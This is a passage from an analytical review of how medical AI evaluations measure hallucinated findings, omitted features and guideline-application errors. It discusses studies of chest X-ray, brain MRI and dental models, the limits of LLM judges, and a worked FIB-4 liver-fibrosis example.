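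Another experiment in the same paper gives reason to doubt the root-cause labels. Yan and colleagues gave six models access to retrieved medical literature for cases from January 2026. Scores rose by 0.3 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and by 6.8 for Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, and the researchers took the gains as evidence that failures stem from knowledge gaps. For Qwen3-14B, at least, that is hard to reconcile with labels that put knowledge gaps near the bottom of the list of causes. The two analyses used different cases, so both could be correct. As a basic check, two clinicians could label a random 50 of the low-scoring answers without seeing GPT-4.1's labels, then report how often they agreed with each other and with GPT-4.1 on each cause.

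## Hallucinated findings

To count hallucinated findings, raters have to split a report into single claims, because a paragraph with one invented nodule may also contain five correct statements. They then check each claim against the image or record and mark it as supported, contradicted (the input shows otherwise) or absent (nothing in the input could settle it).

### Checking one claim at a time

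Suppose a model receives one chest X-ray and a referral note that mentions past radiotherapy. The X-ray shows a 2 cm nodule in the right upper lobe and the shadow of a nipple, and is otherwise normal. The model's report makes six claims:

| Claim | What the input contains | Mark | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal heart size | Normal heart size | Supported | None |
| 2 cm nodule in the left upper lobe | The nodule is in the right upper lobe | Contradicted | Wrong place |
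| 8 mm nodule at the right base | A nipple shadow at that spot | Contradicted | Real structure misread |
| Fluid around the left lung | No fluid | Contradicted | Invented finding |
| Nodule has grown since the last X-ray | No earlier X-ray | Absent | Invented finding |
| Scarring from radiotherapy | Radiotherapy in the note, but no scarring on the X-ray | Contradicted | Imported from the history |

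The last four claims are hallucinated findings, but the misplaced nodule is not, because the nodule exists. Separating the four is still useful because they probably need different remedies. Better image reading might prevent the error about the nipple shadow, while withholding the note might stop the model from reporting scarring. A rater also has to check claims about the image against the image alone, or the mention of radiotherapy in the note will make the claim of scarring look supported.

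Specialised models also misread images. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) gave their company's X-ray model an artificial chest X-ray with an apple inside the chest. The model reported a breast implant and kept to that answer when challenged. A heat map of the image regions that influenced the answer centred on the apple, so the model had misread an object that was in the image.

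Raters also need a rule for splitting sentences into claims. "Small left pleural effusion" could count as one claim or as three, about presence, side and size. If the patient's small effusion is actually on the right, the report has one wrong claim out of one under the first rule and one out of three under the second.

### Per claim, per report or per patient

Once the hallucinated claims have been marked, the hallucination rate depends on whether the evaluator calculates it per claim, per report or per patient. Suppose two models each write one report per X-ray for ten patients, who have two X-rays each. Model A makes four claims per report and hallucinates eight in total, each in a different patient. Model B makes 20 claims per report and hallucinates 20 in total, two in every report on five of the patients.

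| Share with a hallucinated finding | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 8 of 80 (10%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| Reports | 8 of 20 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Patients | 8 of 10 (80%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |

Model B is better per claim, worse per report and better per patient. Its long reports improve its rate per claim, because statements such as "no broken ribs" add easy correct claims. The share of reports with a hallucinated finding is probably the most useful figure for a doctor who has to correct them, but it should appear beside the average number of claims per report.

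Real reports differ in length even more than these. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), five specialised models and hospital radiologists reported on X-rays from 478 emergency patients. The radiologists' median report was 5 words long, and MedGemma's was 275.

The published rates in that study are easy to misread because they are shares of ratings, not reports, and three radiologists rated every report. MedGemma's 77 hallucinations in 1,425 ratings (5.4%) could come from as few as 26 reports, if the raters nearly always agreed, or as many as 77, if no two raters flagged the same report. Between 5% and 16% of its reports therefore contained something that at least one radiologist considered a hallucination.

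The number of errors per report also depends on the mix of patients. *RadMatch* (2026) compares generated reports with radiologists' reports finding by finding and counts both missed and added findings as errors. The best chest X-ray models made 0.37 significant errors per report on one public collection and 2.08 on another, more than five times as many. But the first collection consists mostly of normal X-rays and has 0.65 significant findings per report, compared with 2.9 in the second. Dividing errors by findings gives much closer rates of 0.57 and 0.72.

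### Seven models with and without the history

In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists checked seven models' readings of medical images for invented findings. The 180 images were divided equally between X-rays, CT and MRI, and each was chosen to show the decisive abnormality clearly. The models were ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.0, Perplexity AI, Google Vision AI, LLaVA-1.6 and LLaVA-Med-v1.5, a version of LLaVA built for medicine. Each model read every image twice, once with no other information and once with the patient's age, sex and main complaint.

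| Of 1,260 answers in each condition | Image alone | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 134 (10.6%) | 302 (24.0%) |
| At least one fabricated finding | 1,026 (81.4%) | 849 (67.4%) |
| Wrong type of scan or part of the body | 86 (6.8%) | 31 (2.5%) |

The radiologists defined a fabrication as a reported imaging finding that was explicitly absent from the image, so these errors were observed directly, not inferred from wrong diagnoses. However, the definition doesn't separate invented findings from misread structures.

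The history seems to have reduced fabrication, but the models given the history also had to name the imaging finding behind their diagnosis. Without the history they only had to name a diagnosis, which gave the raters less text to check. The drop in fabrications was also about as large as the gain in accuracy, with 177 fewer answers containing a fabrication and 168 more correct diagnoses. The history may have reduced fabrication by helping the models guess the disease, not by helping them see the image any better, because a model that names the right disease will usually describe findings that are really there. The researchers noticed that all the models often relied on the written information in their explanations, even when it was vague.

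A doctor who checked only whether a model's explanation made sense would miss most fabricated findings. The radiologists judged whether each described finding would fit the stated diagnosis, whether or not it was in the image. For Gemini 2.0, 95.6% of the descriptions fitted, but 51.7% of its answers contained a hallucination, the lowest rate of the seven models.

The researchers tested all seven models between December 2024 and March 2025. The models are now old, so the study is more useful for its method than for the rates it reports.

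### When false positives are the main evidence

In *Opportunities and Challenges of Visual Large Language Models in Imaging Diagnostics*, Nelles, Abou Zeid and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 100 brain MRI examinations of patients with cancer. Half showed a metastasis (a tumour that had spread from elsewhere) and half showed none. The models received two images of a single slice, along with the patient's history and the reason for the scan, and had to give the size and position of any lesion.

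GPT-4o and Claude both reported a lesion on all 50 scans that had one, a sensitivity of 100%. But GPT-4o also reported a lesion on 46 of the 50 clear scans and Claude on 48, so their specificity was 8% and 4%. A model that reported a lesion on every scan would have had the same sensitivity. Some of the detections also seem to have been lucky, because GPT-4o placed the lesion on the correct side of the brain in 31 of 50 scans and Claude in 38, while guessing would have been right about 25 times. Counting only detections on the correct side would lower sensitivity to 62% for GPT-4o and 76% for Claude.

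A radiologist identified the hallucinated lesions by comparing each report with the images. Each model also reported extra lesions on 6 of the 50 scans with a single metastasis. But the radiologist did not record whether a blood vessel or other structure was at the reported position, so the counts can't distinguish invented lesions from misread structures.

Nelles and colleagues suspect that a history of cancer biased the models towards reporting metastases. They cite an earlier study of GPT-4V in which adding the history raised both accuracy and the number of hallucinations. In the seven-model study, adding it raised accuracy but reduced hallucinations, so its effect probably depends on the prompt and the cases. A simple test would be to give the models the brain scans without the history.

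The evidence is less direct in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis* (Hassanein, Hussein and colleagues, 2026), a study of disease around the tips of tooth roots. ChatGPT-5 was given 256 dental X-rays, half of which had been judged abnormal and half normal by three oral radiologists. It labelled 112 X-rays in each group abnormal, which gives a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 12.5%. Its labels were therefore unrelated to whether disease was present. Half of the 32 X-rays that it labelled normal were abnormal, the same proportion as in the whole set, so a normal label gives a dentist no reason to read an X-ray less carefully. This counts against Hassanein and colleagues' suggestion that the model could serve as a first screen because it misses few lesions.

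Nobody in this study checked whether ChatGPT-5 had invented findings. The prompt asked for a list of features, including the border of any lesion, and the model described a border on 224 X-rays, the same number that it called abnormal. It therefore seems to have described the border of a lesion on about 112 X-rays where the experts saw no lesion. Such a description is more specific than a bare false positive, but a normal dark area near the root could have prompted it, so these totals don't prove that the model invented lesions.

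Other feature-level results from the study are hard to use because its tables are inconsistent. According to one table, the experts saw expansion of the outer bone on 42 of the 256 X-rays, but according to another, they saw it on 108 of the 128 abnormal ones.

False positives can also arise because the input doesn't contain enough information. In *Clinical Failure of General-Purpose AI in Photographic Scoliosis Assessment* (Aydin, Bedre Duygu and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4o diagnosed a curved spine in all 23 adolescents who only had uneven posture. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ruled it out in 5 of the 23. Two orthopaedic residents who saw the same photographs ruled it out in only 6 and 5, so many of the models' errors may reflect the limits of the photographs rather than invention. Comparing a model with people who have the same input helps to show how many of its false positives are due to the model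 itself.

General models can also miss real findings. *Vision-Language Models Miss Lung Nodules* (2026), a summary from DQBM, a research department in Zurich, reports that six models detected at most 27.3% of the nodules on 247 chest X-rays but had moderate to excellent specificity. *A comparative accuracy study of multimodal LLMs, VLM and agent-based framework* found the same pattern for lung nodules in general models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One model can report a lesion on nearly every brain scan while others miss most lung nodules, so neither result describes general models as a class.

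### General and specialised models on the same X-rays

For a task-specific classifier, the closest equivalent to a hallucinated finding is a confident false positive, such as a score of 0.97 for fluid around the lung in a patient who has none. To compare the classifier with a general model, an evaluator has to reduce the general model's prose to the list of conditions that the classifier scores.

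In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 856 chest X-rays. The specialised model, BiomedCLIP, compares an image with a fixed list of labels and reports those that match closely enough, so its output resembles a classifier's. For each X-ray, the models were asked to describe all the findings, answer a yes-or-no question about one finding, and list possible diagnoses. Software then searched the answers for 12 conditions, accounting for negations such as "no evidence of", and compared the results with labels extracted from radiologists' reports.

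Wang and Li count omissions as hallucinations, so their overall rates of 62 to 82% combine missed findings with invented ones. This problem doesn't arise for the 153 X-rays labelled normal, because they have no abnormalities for a model to omit.

| | BiomedCLIP | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal X-rays: answers with a false finding | 7.6% | 54.0% | 89.1% |
| All X-rays: descriptions with a false or missing finding | 79.1% | 86.9% | 95.7% |
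| Yes-or-no questions: balanced accuracy | 74.1% | 74.2% | 52.7% |

BiomedCLIP made far fewer errors than the general models on normal X-rays, but much of this advantage probably came from reporting very little. A model that never reported an abnormality would fail only on the 703 abnormal X-rays, which are 82.1% of the total, and BiomedCLIP's descriptions failed on 79.1%. On yes-or-no questions about a named finding, BiomedCLIP and GPT-5.1 were equally accurate. The large gap on normal X-rays therefore reflects how readily each model reports findings without being asked about them more than how well it can tell whether they are present.

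Some of the general models' false findings may also occur because the models were asked for possible diagnoses. A model that mentions pneumonia as a possibility on a normal X-ray hasn't necessarily reported it as present, but a keyword search would probably count it as a false finding.

Wang and Li recommend yes-or-no questions as an easy way to reduce hallucinations, since Gemini's rate fell from 95.7% for full descriptions to 20.8%. But the right answer was yes for 79% of the questions, so a model that always answered yes would have been wrong on only 21% of them. Gemini's two scores imply that it said yes to about nine in ten questions about absent findings, so its low rate came from the mix of questions rather than better reading.

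An LLM judge also rated the severity of errors, and for BiomedCLIP its results conflict with the keyword search. The judge found severe hallucinations in 32.8% of the model's answers on normal X-rays, although the keyword search found false findings of any severity in only 7.6%. The judge had the full radiology reports and may have counted errors outside the 12 conditions. It also rated only four of the 38 answers that human raters considered free of hallucinations as clean, so it exaggerates the errors of a model that makes few of them.

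Reducing false findings can increase omissions. When Wang and Li counted a finding if any of the six models reported it, the fabrication rate was 32.9% and the omission rate was 12.4%. Requiring at least three models to report it cut fabrication to 5.4% but raised omission to 53.0%. Raising a classifier's decision threshold has a similar effect. A hallucination rate therefore means little without the omission rate.

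Specialised models that write full reports vary widely in how often they hallucinate. Mall and colleagues quote a study of chest X-rays in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in which MedRAX had the highest hallucination rate, at 53.8%, and Harrison.Rad 1 the lowest, at 5.7%. MAIRA-2's rate was 19.3%. Gemini 2.5, the only general model of the four, had the second-lowest rate, at 10.8%. Mall and colleagues work for the company that makes Harrison.Rad 1, although radiologists at outside hospitals did the rating.

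A model's measured hallucination rate can depend as much on the definition of hallucination as on the model. In the emergency study, Lim and colleagues counted a statement as a hallucination only if it gave information that a single frontal X-ray could not have provided, such as a comparison with an earlier scan. This definition includes claims that a rater would mark as absent, but excludes most claims that the image contradicts. By this definition, the commercial model AIRead hallucinated in 0.3% of ratings and MAIRA-2 in 17.4%.

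Lim and colleagues separately compared the reported findings with same-day CT scans. AIRead reported a cloudy area in the lung for 65 of the 221 patients whose CT showed none, and the radiologists did so for 33. A buyer who saw only the 0.3% could easily conclude that AIRead almost never reports something that isn't there. The paper's affiliations include Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead, but the paper also includes the CT comparison that reveals these errors.

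GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash are the newest general models in these comparisons of false findings, and later versions may produce fewer. Evaluators could test this well with the same X-rays and questions, provided they report false and missed findings separately.

### Why rates on text records are lower

Language models produce much less unsupported content when they rearrange existing text. *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026) used an openly available language model to convert written radiology reports into structured templates. Residents found unsupported content in 5 of 513 X-ray reports (1.0%) and 6 of 407 CT reports (1.5%).

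When a model sorts a radiology report into fields, a radiologist has already read the image and described what is abnormal. The model can copy "small left effusion" from the report and only has to put it in the right field. When the model reads an image, it has to write the description itself, and it can fall back on stock phrases if a shadow is faint. A model could therefore extract findings from reports almost perfectly and still invent findings on half of the X-rays it reads.

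The typical error also changes. Among the 50 restructured X-ray reports with the lowest text-similarity scores, the main problem was incomplete transcription in 31, wrong or misplaced text in 16 and a hallucination in only one. The pattern was similar for CT, with 32 incomplete transcriptions, 13 cases of wrong or misplaced text and 3 hallucinations.

Hallucinations are also easier to identify in text than in images. A rater can search a written report for the word "effusion", but two radiologists may disagree about whether a faint shadow on an X-ray is an effusion. In the study that tested GPT-4V on picture quizzes, physicians agreed least about flaws in the image descriptions. Disagreement between raters therefore makes hallucination rates more uncertain for images than for text.

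## Omitted features

An evaluator can find hallucinations by checking what a model wrote, but to count omissions they first need a list of what the answer should have contained. The count depends on that list. For example, if a chest X-ray shows a lung nodule and an old, healed rib fracture, a model that reports only the nodule has omitted half of the findings if the list includes the fracture and none if it doesn't.

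### Listing what the answer should contain

LLM judges are much worse at noticing missing facts than added or altered ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made flawed copies of medical consultation notes, removing one fact in 293 copies and adding or altering one in 202. Eight versions of an LLM judge then scored the flawed and intact notes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the judges achieved 0.79 to 0.94 at distinguishing intact notes from those with an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

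Rewording the judge's instructions barely helped. Having the judge list the facts in the consultation transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more, but the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of intact notes. Human reviewers may not share this weakness, since physicians in an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite caught omissions about as often as other errors.

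A clinician's own note is a poor substitute for a list of the facts in a consultation. Fox and colleagues checked clinicians' notes for 53 of the 57 consultations in one public collection and found an average of 10.7 material discrepancies with the transcripts, most commonly missing facts. Deciding which facts matter is also difficult. When two language models graded the importance of the same details, their agreement was low (kappa 0.18). Agreement was higher with a written rubric (kappa 0.66), but that study used a different pair of models and different details.

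Another way to find omissions is to learn what clinicians usually include. Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a system on hospital summaries from before language models were common. It predicts which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would include, then flags those that a generated summary lacks. Two clinicians reviewed 25 admissions and confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions flagged by this system per summary, compared with 3.3 flagged by a language-model pipeline. Both figures include omissions that only one clinician confirmed. Neither figure measures how many omissions the summaries contained, because nobody counted those that both systems missed. A system trained this way is also unlikely to flag facts that clinicians habitually leave out.

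### Where a feature can drop out

A model can lose a relevant feature at several points between the input and the final answer. Suppose a 60-year-old with a cough has an X-ray that shows pneumonia and a small area of bone destruction in one rib. The bone destruction could mean that a cancer has spread.

| Kind of omission | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Feature not perceived | Describes the pneumonia and calls the ribs normal |
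| Feature perceived but not used | Describes the damaged rib, then gives pneumonia as the explanation for everything |
| Diagnosis left off the list of candidates | Says the rib needs an explanation, but considers only infection and injury |
| Content left out of the final answer | Considers cancer in its reasoning, but the final answer recommends only antibiotics |

If the model's output doesn't mention the rib damage, the evaluator can't tell whether the model failed to detect it or detected it but left it out. Asking "Is any rib abnormal?" may help, but the question could prompt the model to answer yes.

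Scoring a model's use of evidence separately from its decisions can show at which stage a feature is lost. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored 30 general and medical language models this way, using the records of 405 patients with a cancer of the upper throat. When the task was to plan further tests, the small medical model HealthGPT-Pro-4B scored 93.1 out of 100 for identifying the available evidence, close to GPT-5.1's 94.3. But it scored only 37.3 for its decisions, compared with 96.7 for GPT-5.1. It had mentioned the relevant findings without working out which tests were needed.

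Omissions outnumbered errors in 29 of the 30 models, but the balance depended on the task. In planning tests, models omitted 33.4% of the required decisions and got 0.3% wrong. In staging, where they had to assign the cancer to set categories, they omitted 3.1% and got 48.2% wrong. A model asked for a category nearly always gives one, so its weakness appears as an error, while a model asked for an open-ended plan can leave things out.

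### Conditions outside the label set

A task-specific classifier can't report a condition that isn't on its list, and a test limited to the listed conditions never reveals these omissions. Suppose a set of X-rays contains 100 abnormal findings, of which 80 are on the classifier's list. The classifier detects 72 of those 80. A general model detects only 64 of them but also 15 of the other 20, so it detects more findings overall, 79 against 72.

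| Findings detected | Classifier | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Listed conditions only | 72 of 80 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All findings | 72 of 100 (72%) | 79 of 100 (79%) |

The classifier does better on the conditions it has labels for, but worse overall. A hospital that wants to detect one of those conditions needs the first row, while one that wants to replace a general reading of the X-ray needs the second. To produce the second row, experts have to list the findings without looking at the classifier's labels. The HalluCXR comparison in the previous section covered only 12 conditions, so it could not show how often either kind of model missed anything else.

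Broad labels cause a similar problem. If a classifier has a single label for "fracture" and an X-ray shows two fractures, it gets full marks even if it detects only one.

### ClinEdge and the second fracture

General models can also miss a second fracture. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) gave 32 difficult cases, mostly in orthopaedics, to seven publicly available systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Fable 5. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the answers against what had happened to each patient, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades. Only 47 of the 224 answers passed. The researchers had chosen cases with a feature they expected to cause errors, so this result does not show how often the models fail in everyday use.

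The researchers identified 18 kinds of failure from the grading notes. They describe partial readings as the most dangerous failures with images, because a system would confidently report one abnormality and stop looking for others. On one hip X-ray, all seven systems missed a hidden second fracture. Radiologists make the same mistake, which they call "satisfaction of search".

One of the four cases that Sharma and colleagues published in full is less clear. A 25-year-old man had broken his femur and kneecap in a road accident. Two systems found both fractures, one found only the femur fracture, and three did not make a correct diagnosis. The X-ray failed to upload to the seventh. Only one of the six systems that received the X-ray therefore clearly stopped at the first finding.

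The proposed measure, "secondary-finding recall", is the share of expert-identified findings in each image that a system reports. It would be more informative than a pass or fail, but it doesn't distinguish a system that stops early from one that detects very little. It would help to report separately how often a system finds the second abnormality after finding the first.

Four of the seven systems chose the right option when the same case had multiple-choice answers, while two passed when they had to write their own answer. The surgeon's notes suggest that the options helped the systems reach a better diagnosis. Some systems may therefore be able to recognise a second fracture when prompted to look for it, although they may have guessed from the options.

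Some apparent omissions occurred because the system never received the image. In one case, a system responded that no CT scan had been uploaded. The overall pass rate also counts as failures four answers that Perplexity could not complete for technical reasons. Evaluators should record such cases separately, because they don't show whether a system can read the image.

ClinEdge did not include any specialised models or physicians, so it can't show whether either would have done better. Its creators may offer testing on the 28 unpublished cases as a service to AI developers.

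### Me-LLaMA and unfinished reasoning

The largest reported difference in omissions between a general and a medical model comes from Wu and colleagues' study of clinical text. They asked four models to reason step by step about hospital records in three tasks, one on predicting death and two on diagnosis. An LLM judge then checked the reasoning for three kinds of error.

| Share of reasoning traces with each fault | Me-LLaMA-70B (medical) | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
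|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 87.8% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Incompleteness | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Hallucination | 27.5% | 7.7% | 25.4% | 23.1% |

Wu and colleagues attribute Me-LLaMA's omissions to its training, which consisted mainly of medical questions and answers rather than patient records. This is plausible, but the figures don't rule out the simpler explanation that the model stopped writing too early. A trace counted as incomplete if it was cut off, too vague or insufficient to justify the answer. A model that stops after one sentence will also leave out most of the relevant facts, so the same fault would count as both incompleteness and omission.

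Of Me-LLaMA's reasoning traces, 87.8% had an omission and 96.8% were incomplete, so at least 84.6% had both faults. Only 3.2% were complete, which leaves very few traces in which to look for omissions separately from incompleteness.

Other results from the study suggest that medical tuning doesn't have this effect in general. Across all 87 tasks, when the models weren't asked to reason, the medical models HuatuoGPT-o1-72B and MedGemma-27B scored 41.0 and 40.8, and the general models Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B scored 41.6 and 39.9. However, the researchers did not count omissions for the other medical models, and a model can score well while explaining its answers badly.

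Asking for step-by-step reasoning also lowered Me-LLaMA's average score by only 3.0 points, compared with 3.5 for GPT-4o. If Me-LLaMA's answers had depended on its written reasoning, such large omissions from that reasoning should probably have lowered its score more. Me-LLaMA may have reached its answers in some other way and added brief reasoning to them, though these averages cover many more tasks than the three in the error analysis.

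To help settle the question, the researchers could count the traces that hit the output limit and rerun those cases with a higher limit. They could also test Llama 2, the older general model from which Me-LLaMA's developers built it. If Llama 2 left out just as much, medical tuning would not be the cause.

The gap between 87.8% and 1.7% is too large for errors by the judge to explain, but GPT-4o's 1.7% may be too low because the clinical check covered the judge's precision but not its recall. Fox and colleagues found that other judges missed many omissions.

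### Lists of candidate diagnoses

A differential diagnosis is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Leaving a disease off it can matter even if the final diagnosis is right, because doctors use the list to choose tests. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 general models on 29 published cases, revealing each case in stages. The models had to suggest possible diagnoses, choose tests, make a final diagnosis and plan treatment.

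*AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a summary from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, reports that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. Taken literally, this would mean the models are almost useless at suggesting possible diagnoses.

The scoring was strict, however. Each question asked readers to select every correct option. A medical student matched the model's written answer to the options, and the answer failed if it missed even one correct option or included an incorrect one.

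A model can judge most options correctly and still fail most questions under this rule. If a question has eight options and the model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole question right only about 17% of the time (0.8⁸).

The study's other results suggest that something like this happened. Rao and colleagues also calculated graded accuracy, and each model averaged between 81% and 90% across all questions. In their regression, differentials scored about 21 percentage points lower than final diagnoses. If final diagnoses scored between 90% and 100%, differentials would have scored roughly 70% to 80%. Differentials were still the weakest area, but by much less than the failure rates suggest.

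The failure rate also can't show whether the models failed by leaving out correct diagnoses. Rao and colleagues conclude that language models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", but a model that listed too many diagnoses would have failed just as often. They could test their explanation by reporting how many correct options each model left out and how many incorrect ones it added.

The researchers turned off the optional reasoning settings and web search to compare the basic models, so the results probably understate what those models could do. They also did not test physicians, and a failure rate of 80% is hard to interpret without a human score under the same rule.

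In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, published in *Science* in April 2026, physicians rated differentials for 76 emergency patients without knowing who had written them. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis at first assessment in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0 to 55.3% for attending physicians. This doesn't contradict the study of 21 models, which used different cases and models. The scoring was also more lenient, because it accepted a nearly correct diagnosis and didn't penalise a list for leaving out less likely ones.

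### Synthetic Hospital and the missing half

Summaries of patient records provide the clearest example of models leaving out information without inventing any. In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) built records for 1,268 fictional patients from medical exam questions. Because they knew which findings each exam question contained, they could list what a summary should include without relying on a doctor's notes. They tested ten general models on 200 of the patients.

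The models left out 45 to 62% of the listed findings, and 47 to 79% when asked to summarise a record for one specialty, such as cardiology. They rarely hallucinated, with rates between 0.1% and 0.9%.

Physicians left out far more of the listed findings than the models did, so these rates don't mean that the summaries lacked half of what a doctor would need. Seven physicians did the same task for 13 of the patients and scored only 0.05, compared with 0.39 to 0.55 for the models. The researchers call this score F1, but for all ten models it equals exactly one minus the omission rate, which implies that the physicians omitted about 95% of the findings. They did much better at identifying the patients' diagnoses, with an average score close to the models', so they had probably not misunderstood the records.

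The difference may arise because the question asked for the patient's current problems and clinical course, while the list consisted of individual findings, such as fever and rebound tenderness. A physician might reasonably write "perforated appendicitis, treated" and leave out the symptoms, and the software that checked the summaries would then give no credit for them.

The list was also incomplete because the researchers capped it at 20 findings per patient. They describe one patient who had a perforated appendix, then a diabetic crisis, then respiratory failure that required intensive care. The list reached 20 findings before it got to the respiratory failure. A summary could omit every finding from this most recent and most dangerous illness and still get full marks.

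The benchmark is still useful for comparing models that receive the same question and list. It also shows how much omission depends on the instructions. In a pilot test, GPT-5.3 scored 0.27 when asked to reason step by step and did better, scoring 0.41, when the prompt included a standardised list of the findings in the record.

### The pull between omission and invention

A score that counts only omissions rewards length. Copying the whole record into the summary would get nearly full marks in Synthetic Hospital, but the summary would be too long to be useful. Longer answers also give a model more opportunities to invent something. If a model invents 5% of its claims however much it writes, doubling the number of claims doubles the expected number of invented ones.

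| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10 | 40 |
| Relevant findings included | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Omission rate | 50% | 10% |
| Expected number of invented claims | 0.5 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one invented claim | 40% | 87% |

The model's claims are equally reliable in both answers. An evaluator who counted only omissions would prefer the long answer, and one who counted only answers with at least one invented claim would prefer the short one. If a missed finding could delay cancer treatment and the invented claims are easy to check, the long answer is probably better. A doctor who doesn't have time to check 40 claims might be safer with the short one.

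Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they changed only the wording of the request. Compared with their standard prompt, a broad, open-ended request lowered the quality of decisions in all 30 models, by a median of 10.5 points. A detailed checklist raised it in 28 of the 30, by a median of 2.2 points, but also made answers less faithful to the patient's record in 28 models. In one case, the checklist led a model to add a useful grade for the patient's mouth inflammation, but also to report unconfirmed inflammation of the oesophagus.

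Omissions can be reduced without increasing hallucinations. Adding the standardised findings to the prompt did this in the Synthetic Hospital pilot, perhaps because the model could copy the extra content from the prompt. A better model can also reduce both omissions and errors. GPT-5.1 had the lowest omission rate of the 30 models in the cancer study, at 5.2%, and an error rate of 3.7%. The medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-7B omitted 42.5% of what the criteria required, but it is a much smaller model, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of medical tuning.

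An evaluator could compare a general model with a medical one fairly by asking both for the same number of findings, ranked by importance, and checking them against a list that experts wrote in advance. Neither model could then reduce its omissions just by writing more. For a classifier, the evaluator could take the same number of its highest-scoring labels and count as an omission any finding on the experts' list that it has no label for.

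## Mistakes in applying guidelines

A model can report every relevant finding and still give the wrong advice, because many diagnostic decisions also depend on a rule from a clinical guideline. Using such a rule takes about seven steps: recognising that a rule is needed, choosing the right guideline and edition, extracting the inputs, calculating, comparing the result with a threshold, checking for exceptions, and recommending what to do next. Mistakes at different steps can lead to the same wrong advice, as in the lung-nodule example.

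### The FIB-4 index, step by step

The fibrosis-4 index (FIB-4) estimates a patient's risk of advanced fibrosis, or scarring of the liver. It uses the patient's age, two liver enzymes (AST and ALT, in units per litre) and the platelet count (in billions per litre):

FIB-4 = (age × AST) / (platelets × √ALT)

Suppose a 60-year-old with type 2 diabetes has an AST of 60, an ALT of 49 and a platelet count of 180. The patient's FIB-4 index is (60 × 60) / (180 × √49) = 3,600 / 1,260 = 2.86. A score below 1.3 usually means a low risk of advanced liver fibrosis and a score above 2.67 means a high risk, while scores in between are indeterminate. This patient is therefore at high risk.

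| Step | Example of a mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise that a rule is needed | Calls the AST slightly raised and never calculates FIB-4 | No risk category |
| Choose the guideline and edition | Follows a superseded edition or another country's guideline | Possibly a different next test |
| Extract the inputs | Reads the age as 50 | 2.38, indeterminate |
| Calculate | Leaves out the square root | 0.41, low risk |
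| Compare with the threshold | Gets 2.86 but puts the upper cut-off at 3 | Indeterminate |
| Check exceptions | Overlooks a note of acute hepatitis, which can raise the score temporarily | High risk, perhaps wrongly |
| Recommend | Reports a high risk, then advises a repeat blood test in three years | Delayed assessment |

Leaving out the square root is the worst of the numerical mistakes here, because it moves the patient from the highest category to the lowest. It is also easy to identify, since 3,600 / (180 × 49) gives the incorrect score of 0.41. The score of 2.38 is harder to trace because reading either the age or the AST as 50 would produce it, so the evaluator would need to see the model's working to tell which happened.

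Some mistakes don't change the category. If the model read the age as 57, the score would be 2.71 and the patient would still be at high risk. A small error can also change the category and still be marked correct. *MedCalc-Bench*, the calculation test discussed earlier, accepts answers within 5% of the correct value. If the true FIB-4 were 2.70, an answer of 2.57 would count as correct but put the patient in the indeterminate range. Evaluators should therefore mark the number and the category separately.

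Two studies divide clinical calculation in similar ways. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) lists the steps as extracting the values, recalling the formula and doing the arithmetic, and notes that recalling the formula includes getting the right version. One common equation for kidney function, for example, has 2009 and 2021 versions. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) used an LLM judge to check each stage of a calculation and defined five kinds of error: a wrong or distorted formula, a wrong input, a missing input, a misjudged threshold and faulty arithmetic. A missing input deserves its own category because a model that assumes a normal platelet count when the record doesn't give one can still produce a plausible score.

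Neither list includes recognising that a score is needed or deciding what to do with the result. Those steps matter in practice because laboratory reports don't usually include an instruction to calculate FIB-4. A model can also react to a rule that doesn't apply, as the encoders may have done when radiology reports contained automatically inserted guideline templates.

### Checking the rule before marking the answer

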